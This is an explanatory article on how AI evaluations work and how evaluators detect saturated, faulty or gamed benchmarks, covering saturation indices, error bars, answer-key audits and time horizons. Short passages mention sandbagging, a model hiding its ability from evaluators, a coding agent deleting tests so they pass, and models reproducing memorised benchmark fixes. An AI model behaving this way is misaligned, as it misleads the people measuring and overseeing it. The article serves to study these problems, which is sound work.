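# Whether AI models can outrun their evaluations, and how evaluators detect saturated or gamed tests

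## What a test score can and cannot show about a model's ability

To evaluate an AI model, evaluators give it a task, let it work under set conditions, and apply a rule to decide whether it succeeded. The task may be answering a multiple-choice chemistry question or using a computer to repair a broken program over many hours. Developers run evaluations to find out whether a new model improves on the last one, and customers look at the results when choosing a product. Both developers and governments rely on them to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm. By late 2026, the strongest models were passing nearly every task in many tests that researchers had built to be hard for them. Whether those tests still measure anything depends partly on logic that applies to any test.

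*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines the parts of an evaluation. Each attempt at a task is a trial. The grader decides whether the attempt passes, and it can be a program, a second AI model working from written criteria, or a person. The trace is the full record of the attempt: what the model wrote, which tools it used and what the tools returned. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of things when the attempt ends. A booking agent may end with a message that the flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation, and a grader that checks only the message will record a pass.

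A benchmark is a fixed, reusable evaluation whose scores people compare across models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks passed, and it means little unless you know the ceiling, the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. The ceiling is often below 100% because some questions have wrong answer keys or no clear answer. In 2024, Gema and colleagues checked by hand 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions, and estimated that 6.5% of the benchmark's questions contained an error. A model that knew every answer would therefore score around 93% or 94%.

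The other reference point is the human baseline, the score or time people achieve on the same tasks. It depends heavily on which people are chosen. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU, reported a score of 34.5% for online crowd workers without specialist training and an estimated 89.8% for experts. The expert estimate was based on the scores of top exam candidates, with educated guesses where those scores were unavailable. A headline about "human-level" performance on MMLU could refer to either figure.

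### What follows from a pass, and from a failure

A test result can put a lower bound on a model's ability, but not an upper bound. If a model finds a flaw in a piece of software and writes working code to exploit it, without hints and without having seen the answer, it has shown that it can do so, even if it fails later. If it fails the test, it may lack the skill, or it may have lacked the right tool, enough time or a clear instruction. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) build their argument on this asymmetry in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

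Even a good result is limited evidence of ability. A model that guesses on four-option questions will get about a quarter of them right, so one correct answer proves little and evaluators look at the score over many questions. A single success also doesn't show that a model is reliable. Anthropic calculates that a model with a 75% success rate will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a 60% score on a standard set of security questions predicts performance on similar questions, but real attacks don't resemble those questions.

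A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than its success, because the result can depend heavily on the test conditions. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's best performance elicitation; it covers the prompts, the tools, the computing budget and any extra training. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common class of memory flaws. When a project named Naptime put the same model inside better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. GPT-4 Turbo is now obsolete, and newer models may need less help of this kind, but test conditions still affect scores. In tests by the evaluation company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.55% with its thinking mode off and 85.86% with it on, although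 the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning in both cases. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI can do, concludes that a claim about ability that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about only one testing configuration.

A test can suggest an upper bound on a model's ability only if it contains tasks that the model still fails after a serious effort to make it succeed. Barnett and Thiergart argue that behavioural tests cannot establish an upper bound at all, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical argument to the same effect. If a model can draw every distinction its evaluator can, as well as finer ones, and knows how the evaluator judges, it can answer as though it lacked the finer ability, and its answers will not reveal the concealment. Behavioural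 tests therefore show a minimum level of ability, and an evaluator who wants to infer a limit has to assume that the model is cooperating. The theorem shows that such concealment is possible but gives no evidence that any particular model does this.

Strictly speaking, the objection is right, but it matters less for some practical questions than for others. If the worry is that criminals will misuse a model, evaluators need to know only what criminals could get it to do. The model's failure on a test is useful evidence of that if the evaluators had more skill, better access and more computing power than any likely attacker. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that evaluators meet the condition. The reasoning fails for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out. In practice, then, an upper bound on a model's ability applies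 only to the tasks tested and the help given, and it assumes that the model was trying.

### How ability can outrun a test

Suppose a test has 100 easy questions, two of which have wrong answer keys. Each of the 98 sound questions has a difficulty rating, with the hardest at 5, and a model passes a question whenever its ability is at least equal to that rating. Model A has an ability of 6 and model B an ability of 60. Both pass the 98 sound questions and are marked wrong on the two faulty ones, so both score 98%. From that score, an evaluator can infer only that each model's ability is at least 5.

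Fifty questions of difficulty 20 would distinguish the two models, but ten thousand more easy questions would not, since both models would pass them all. Model A fails all fifty of the harder questions, so its ability lies between 5 and 20. Model B passes them all, so its ability is at least 20, but the evaluator still can't tell how much higher it is. Real models sometimes fail easy questions and pass hard ones, so evaluators estimate probabilities of success instead of assuming a sharp cut-off. Still, a model's ability can in principle exceed what a test can measure, and the score then doesn't show by how much.

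*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of the model, gives results on two benchmarks that measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, against Sol's 30.3%. An evaluator can conclude from the perfect score that Astra is better than Sol, but not whether it barely passed the hardest task or could have solved much harder ones. Astra failed more often than not on ExploitGym, so that benchmark can still measure further improvement.

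The missing upper limit is a practical problem for AI developers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a framework promising stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, known as a capability threshold. Showing that a model has crossed a threshold is comparatively easy, because passing the relevant tests is enough. But a developer that wants to release a model without the extra safeguards has to argue that the upper limit of the model's ability is below the threshold. Near-perfect scores on easier tasks cannot support that claim, however many there are.

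### Three ways to misread a score

An honest, accurate score can mislead if the test was too easy. When the best models all score near the maximum, the test is saturated, and its scores no longer distinguish them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives an example from 2024. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, scored one percentage point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options per question. MMLU was too easy to show the full difference between them. By early 2026, MMLU-Pro was also becoming saturated, with the fifteen leading models scoring within little more than four points of each other. Researchers have since devised a saturation index to measure how saturated a benchmark is.

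A score can also be higher than the model's ability warrants. One cause is contamination, where the model saw the questions or answers during training or found them by searching during the test. Stanford HAI reports that Meta was accused in 2025 of training Llama 4 on benchmark test data, which Meta disputed. For Astra, OpenAI built a fresh version of ExploitBench from flaws dating from June to August 2026, since the model might have come across older ones. The other cause is cheating, where the model satisfies the grader without doing the task as intended. For instance, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. The asymmetry doesn't protect against either problem, because it applies only to passes that the model earned.

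A score can also understate a model's ability, usually because of weak elicitation. A model trained to refuse hacking requests will do badly on a hacking test however skilled it is, which is why OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench and ExploitGym without the safeguards used in its public product. A model might also recognise the test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The task can also be at fault. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is most likely broken. In one airline-booking test, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did, and the grader marked it as a failure.

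These errors can occur together and partly cancel. A score of 60% might come from a weaker model that had seen some of the answers or a stronger one that refused a third of the questions, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone. Evaluators need to rule out inflated scores before claiming that a model can do something, and depressed scores before claiming that it cannot. The second claim also requires a test hard enough for the model to fail.

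### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

Saturation is older than the current generation of models. Researchers introduced GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, in 2018, and the top models beat the human baseline within a year. Models beat the baseline on its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, about as quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues responded by building MMLU, a much more demanding test. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine, which students collected from freely available sources. Most models at the time scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% with a few worked examples in its prompt and about 37.7% without them. A smaller model trained specifically on question answering had the highest score, 48.9%.

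Hendrycks and colleagues expected MMLU to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", and by the standards of the field it was. The leading models scored about 88% in mid-2024. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, reports scores above 90% for the best models. With a ceiling near 94%, MMLU can show almost nothing more about the strongest models of late 2026, although it can still distinguish between weak ones.

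Rein and colleagues published GPQA in 2024 as an attempt to write questions that a clever person with a search engine could not answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes its design. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions. Skilled people from outside the relevant field spent more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access and got 34% right. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions they judged flawed in retrospect. GPT-4 scored 39%. Most reported scores come from GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

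Model scores on GPQA Diamond climbed above 95% in about two years. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists 73% for OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, and 86% for GPT-5, from 2025. On 1 September 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. Each question is worth about half a point, so first and third place are one and a half questions apart, and the top seventeen models are within six questions of each other. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, and treats it as typical of tests that are text-only, easy to grade, and doable by an expert in a few hours. The models' 95% and the experts' 65% do not show that models far surpass scientists, because the experts' figure covers all 448 questions, while Diamond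 keeps only those that its expert checkers got right.

Humanity's Last Exam was released in January 2025 because, according to Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, high scores on MMLU and GPQA had stopped being strong signals of progress. The new benchmark has 2,500 questions written by specialists in many fields, excluding any that models could already answer at the time. Scale AI reported at the launch that models got fewer than 10% of them right. Over the following year, the leading models gained 30 percentage points, according to Stanford HAI. In September 2026 the makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. The first model is still clearly ahead of the next two, but it can gain at most 20 more points.

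## Testing whether a benchmark still separates the best models

On HLE-Diamond, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by eight points, and Astra leads Gemini 4 Neon by 0.9 points, or nine questions out of 1,000. A benchmark still separates the best models if gaps like these are clearly larger than the amount the scores would shift with a different set of questions of the same kind.

The standard error is the usual measure of how much a score would shift with a different set of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a large pool of questions its makers could have asked. If each answer counts as right or wrong, a score s on n questions has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 94% on 400 questions, that is 1.2 percentage points. About 95% of the time, a score falls within 1.96 standard errors of what the model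 would average over the whole pool, so the margin of error here is 2.3 points either way.

The gap between two scores also has a standard error. If the scores come from separate samples of questions, it is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors. If a second model scores 90% on 400 questions, its score has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the four-point gap between the two models has a standard error of 1.9 points. The gap is about 2.1 times its standard error, just above the conventional threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

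### The saturation index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas in a saturation index, a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the best models' scores get closer together. Its inputs are the number of questions and the highest and fifth-highest scores on the benchmark's leaderboard at a given date.

The calculation starts with the standard errors of the first- and fifth-place scores. Akhtar and colleagues use the usual formula but replace n with an "effective" sample size, which by default is the square root of n. They combine the two standard errors into the standard error of the gap, then divide the gap by it to get the normalized range, R, which is the number of standard errors between first and fifth place. The index is S = exp(−R²). S is 1 if the two places are tied, 0.37 if they are one standard error apart, and 0.02 if they are two apart.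 Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.9 or more very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and below 0.01 very low.

If the top model scores 94% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth scores 90%, the effective sample size is √400, or 20. The standard error of the gap is √(0.94 × 0.06/20 + 0.90 × 0.10/20), which is 0.086, or 8.6 points. R is 0.04/0.086, or 0.47, and S is about 0.80, which counts as high saturation. Using all 400 questions in the formula instead lowers the standard error to 1.9 points, raises R to 2.1 and lowers S to about 0.01, which counts as low saturation. The rating changes only because the second calculation assumes that the 400 questions carry more information.

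The same thing happens with real benchmarks. The table below uses the gaps that Akhtar and colleagues report for Humanity's Last Exam, MATH-500 (competition mathematics), LiveBench (a mixed test whose makers regularly replace questions), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The last column repeats their calculation with the full number of questions.

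| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S with √n | S with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The order of the five benchmarks stays the same, but each changes category. MATH-500 goes from very high saturation to low, although its top five models are only five questions apart.

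Akhtar and colleagues calculate standard errors as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, to stop test size from dominating the result. Some correction is reasonable, because ordinary standard errors tend to be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% below their true size. Correcting for that would multiply them by between 1.7 and 2.5. The square-root method multiplies them by 4.5 on a 400-question test and by 7.1 on a 2,500-question test, much more than Messing's finding supports. On Humanity's Last Exam, the first and fifth models were 11.4 points apart, but that gap is too small to distinguish them under Akhtar and colleagues' 95% criterion, which uses the reduced sample size. The index is a reasonable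 way to rank benchmarks by how closely the top models score. The category names are much less reliable, and a developer or regulator shouldn't retire a test just because its index crossed 0.7.

### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, they say the benchmark has stagnated. A better model could still score higher on it.

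The index tests only the first condition. The true ceiling is rarely known, so Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far instead. The leading model is therefore at the ceiling by definition, whether it scores 99% or 40%. The index rates both MATH-500 and LiveBench as very highly saturated, but the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2% on MATH-500 and clustered around 79% on LiveBench. Akhtar and colleagues interpret the LiveBench result as stagnation, which they could see only from the raw scores.

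The index can indicate high saturation while models still have room to improve, as it did for GPQA Diamond. In the leaderboard that Akhtar and colleagues recorded, the top five scores ran from 87.7% for Grok 4 down to 82.9% for GLM 4.6. With Diamond's 198 questions, the index comes to about 0.88, which counts as high saturation. Yet the leading model of September 2026 scored above 95%, at least seven points higher than the earlier top score. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as another benchmark where scores stalled and later rose again.

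The standard-error formula is also limited because it assumes that a score is the share of questions a model got right. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) extends the index to seven writing benchmarks, but evaluators usually score writing with a judge's ratings. Akhtar and colleagues caution that such scores need their own estimates of uncertainty.

### Comparing two models question by question

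A leaderboard reduces hundreds of results per model to one percentage. If two models have answered the same questions, evaluators can learn more by comparing them question by question. Suppose model A passes 376 of 400 questions (94%) and model B passes 366 (91.5%). If evaluators treat the scores as independent samples, the 2.5-point gap has a standard error of 1.8 points and could easily be due to chance.

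Comparing the models question by question shows that model A is probably better, which comparing their percentages did not show. Both models pass 363 questions and both fail 21, so those 384 questions don't help determine which model is better. On the remaining 16, A alone passes 13 and B alone passes 3. If the models were equally good, each of those 16 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 3 would occur only about 2% of the time. The standard error of the paired difference is 1.0 point, so the same gap is 2.5 standard errors.

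Miller's general rule is that the variance of the gap (the square of its standard error) equals the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much they tend to pass and fail the same questions. The more closely their results match question by question, the more precise the comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that models with similar overall scores also tend to do similarly on individual questions.

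Wang also measured how much a model's answers vary between attempts at the same question. This variation is often larger than the variation from the choice of questions, and evaluators can reduce it by running each question several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming tasks, two models that each pass about half the tasks must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison can distinguish them. Pairing reduces the required difference to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, using the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference, while the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors and rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged results over five consecutive stages of training.

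Paired comparison requires the result for every question, which many leaderboards don't publish. Wang's rule of thumb for such cases is that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. By this rule, any gap under about 2.8 points on HLE-Diamond is doubtful. Fable's eight-point lead is real by this standard, but Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are effectively tied. Near the top of GPQA Diamond, two models would have to be almost six questions apart for the difference to be credible, and Vals AI's top seventeen models are all within six questions of one another.

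The standard error can be too small when questions are related to each other. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, are 250 problems translated into different languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in one language will often fail it in the others. Miller found that allowing for this nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM and tripled it on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The more models are compared, the more likely it is that some pair will differ by chance. This is already fairly likely with five models, which make ten pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and concluded that claims about their ranking are justified only with question-by-question pairing and a correction for the number of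 comparisons.

### What makes benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They took most of these from 61 documents that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, keeping benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports, and added others to fill gaps. Twenty-nine had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. That count depends heavily on the choice of √n because benchmarks change category easily. The study's comparisons between kinds of benchmark are more useful, although some of its conclusions go further than the data support.

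Older benchmarks were saturated more often, at 54.5% of those more than five years old against 42.9% of those less than two years old. The average index also rose, from 0.51 to 0.60, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues fitted a statistical model with all the benchmark properties together, age and test size had the most consistent effects. They suggest that developers gradually tune their models to familiar tests, but acknowledge that the study doesn't identify the cause. Older tests were also written for weaker models, so the same pattern would appear even if nobody had tuned anything. The 42.9% may be more striking than the trend, since it means that many benchmarks had stopped separating the top models within two years.

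Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula includes the number of questions, n. If the scores stay the same and n goes up, the standard error shrinks and so does S. Writing more questions is still a sensible way to detect small differences, provided that some of them are hard enough for the top models to fail.

The finding about private tests has received more attention than the evidence justifies. Akhtar and colleagues report no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with secret questions, and their slides list private test sets among the things that do not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. (The paper also gives a count of eight, which would still be too few to detect a moderate effect.) About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so four benchmarks would all be unsaturated by chance about one time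 in sixteen. The study therefore had almost no chance of detecting a benefit from secrecy, since luck could have explained even a result in which none of the four private benchmarks was saturated.

A private test is meant to stop models from seeing the answers in advance, so that their scores reflect their ability. If models then get better at the task, they will saturate a private test too, even though the secrecy worked as intended.

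Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, were still unsaturated after years of use. This fits the idea that experts write harder questions. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of age and authorship. Age also explains the apparent advantage of multilingual benchmarks, which were on average 16 months younger than English-only ones.

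Leaderboards can also mislead because developers stop reporting scores on old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Once the best models are missing from a leaderboard, its top five no longer includes them, and the index describes an earlier generation. A missing score doesn't prove that a test is saturated, since a developer may omit it because of cost or an unflattering result.

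### Finding the ceiling: SWE-bench Verified

When scores on a benchmark level off, evaluators need to know the highest score a model could actually achieve to tell whether the benchmark is saturated or the models have stopped improving. The best way to find out is to check the tasks that every model fails. Some will be hard, but others will have a wrong answer key or a test that no reasonable solution can pass. As models improve, these faulty tasks make up a larger share of their failures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured this share in image recognition. For the five most accurate models on the ImageNet-Hard benchmark, 42% to 48% of errors were on images that an audit had flagged as mislabelled.

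SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case for language models. In each task, a model gets the code of an open-source Python project and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to write the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works and whether the rest of the program still runs. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of the original SWE-bench. Each of 1,699 tasks went to three software engineers for independent review, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI later described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low.

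By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it wasn't clear whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's review of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem that one of them flagged.

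They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details of how the code was written. One task was to make a tool called pyreverse recognise Python's type hints. The hidden tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description had not mentioned. In one such case, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

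If nobody could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The leading model, at 80.9%, would have been within three points of that ceiling, so the benchmark would have been nearly exhausted even though about a fifth of its tasks appeared to be left. This is a rough estimate, because the engineers checked only tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark either, because OpenAI had selected the tasks most likely to be faulty. The MMLU audit didn't select for failures, so its 6.5% error rate applies to the benchmark as a whole.

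The estimate was too low. Later in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks. OpenAI had described those tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, but most were evidently possible. A model can pass one by guessing the unstated requirement, perhaps from the conventions of the surrounding code, or by remembering the original fix.

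OpenAI found evidence that models had memorized parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the software being fixed, had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three other models about every task in the benchmark. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the code of the human-written fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word from another fix, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task and its fix from the task's identification number alone. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* provides independent evidence of memorization. Leading models identified the file containing the bug from the description alone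 in up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks, but in no more than 53% of tasks from projects outside SWE-bench.

These results show that models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how many points that added to their scores. Measuring that effect requires separate methods for detecting contamination. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for memorised fixes and argued that they did not explain its improvement. The two faults OpenAI found make each other worse, because when a test demands something the description leaves out, a model that remembers the answer has an advantage unrelated to programming skill. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it. The company stopped reporting the score and recommended that other developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

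The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, has 731 public tasks, and the best pass rate on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes a second audit, in which an automated filter checked the task instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark less than five months after making it.

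Here too, the best score was higher than the share of sound tasks, partly because faults can raise scores as well as limit them. The engineers thought the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. An audit that looks only at failures will miss most of these tasks, so evaluators should also check a sample of the passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

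### Auditing an answer key in physics

A benchmark can be near its ceiling even when scores are low, because the remaining failures may come from faulty questions or grading. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had Sol attempt 202 of the text-only questions several times each, then sent the 98 that it failed every time to physicists in the relevant subfield. The physicists attributed 86 of these failures to the question or the answer key, 4 to the grader, and 8 to the model.

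If 90 of the 202 questions were impossible to pass, the highest possible score was about 55%. Sol's 47% was then most of the available score, and the benchmark was close to saturation even though it appeared to be half unsolved. Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions, measured Sol's score again and got 78.7%.

That jump is less informative than it looks, because all 86 rejected questions were ones Sol had failed. Removing 86 failures from a set of 202 would raise a score of 47% to about 82% with no change in the model or the grading. The new score is therefore valid only if the specialists were right to reject those questions. Ansari and colleagues point out that in many cases the model's solution was correct and the answer key was wrong, so the specialists weren't simply discarding hard questions. The method also favours Sol over other models, because nobody reviewed the questions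 that only Claude Fable 5 failed. Sol's lead over Fable grew from a quarter of a point before the audit to three points afterwards.

Their results on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in the theory of solids and liquids, are stronger evidence. Ansari and colleagues repaired 29 of the problems, for instance by stating a missing assumption or correcting an answer, and discarded one. Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on almost the same questions, graded the same way. The added assumptions may have made some problems a little easier, although the team says it avoided simplifying the physics. Across all six benchmarks they examined, they attributed 19 of 308 apparent errors to the model.

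Other benchmark makers have found faults on a similar scale. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult, original mathematics problems, written and checked by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) says that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, every model's score went up but the rankings stayed broadly similar. That makes sense if faulty problems lower all strong models' scores by about the same amount. A benchmark with a bad answer key may therefore still rank models in roughly the right order while badly misrepresenting how much room they have to improve.

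Errors also spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model of question difficulty to flag suspicious answers. It found that mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in MMLU-Pro had reappeared in later benchmarks that reused their questions. Statistical flags can quickly show which questions to check first, but someone who knows the subject still has to check them. Wang warns that when a model's answers vary a lot between attempts, it is hard to trace the problem to any particular question.

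### When saturation is good news

People build benchmarks partly in the hope that models will one day pass them, and Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral. If a test is valid, measures a clearly defined ability and has a known ceiling, a cluster of models near that ceiling probably means they have mastered the task. If the models cluster because the test is too small or too noisy to tell them apart, their similar scores may hide real differences. Evaluators also have to confirm that models passed legitimately, including on Cybench, a set of security exercises once called saturated.

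The remaining failures help to tell these situations apart. After their corrections, Ansari and colleagues had 462 physics questions across the six benchmarks, and Sol gave fewer than two acceptable answers in four attempts on only 45 of them. Some of those failures were slips, as when the model calculated three numbers correctly in all four attempts but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves, as the question asked. Others were more systematic, such as conclusions that held for most but not all of the cases the question allowed. A model like this has nearly mastered physics problems with definite answers, but it has an identifiable weakness that a new test could target.

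Mastering a test doesn't mean mastering the whole subject. Ansari and colleagues also set AI agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and by September 2026 the agents had not fully solved any of them. Answering questions with known, checkable answers is only one part of what physicists do, and it is the part that benchmarks measure most easily.

The distinction matters most where a test has an official role. Akhtar and Reuel point out that rules that name particular benchmarks are hard to update as quickly as the benchmarks become outdated. They consider a saturated benchmark with known faults the worst case, because it gives officials false confidence that they have settled a question about what models can do.

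## Estimating ability when nearly every task is solved

When a model passes nearly every task in a test, its pass rate can't rise much further. Evaluators can still learn something from how hard the tasks were, including the few that the model failed. METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is among the most widely cited evidence of how fast AI is improving, and in 2026 the best models came close to solving all the tasks behind it.

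### From pass rates to a time horizon

In early 2026 METR's suite had 228 tasks. Sixty-six were very short software tasks, 157 came from HCAST (a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks), and five were long machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. Each task is self-contained, and a program can grade it.

To measure how long tasks take humans, METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. It did this for 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*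 (2026). The people timed are new to the task, so a new hire or freelancer could do a two-hour task in two hours, but someone who already knew the project might be much faster.

Each model attempts each task about six to eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which p is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 1. The curve then gives it an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a sixteen-hour task. Its "80% horizon" is therefore one hour. Real curves can be much flatter. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10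 minutes.

The time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not, as is often assumed, by how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

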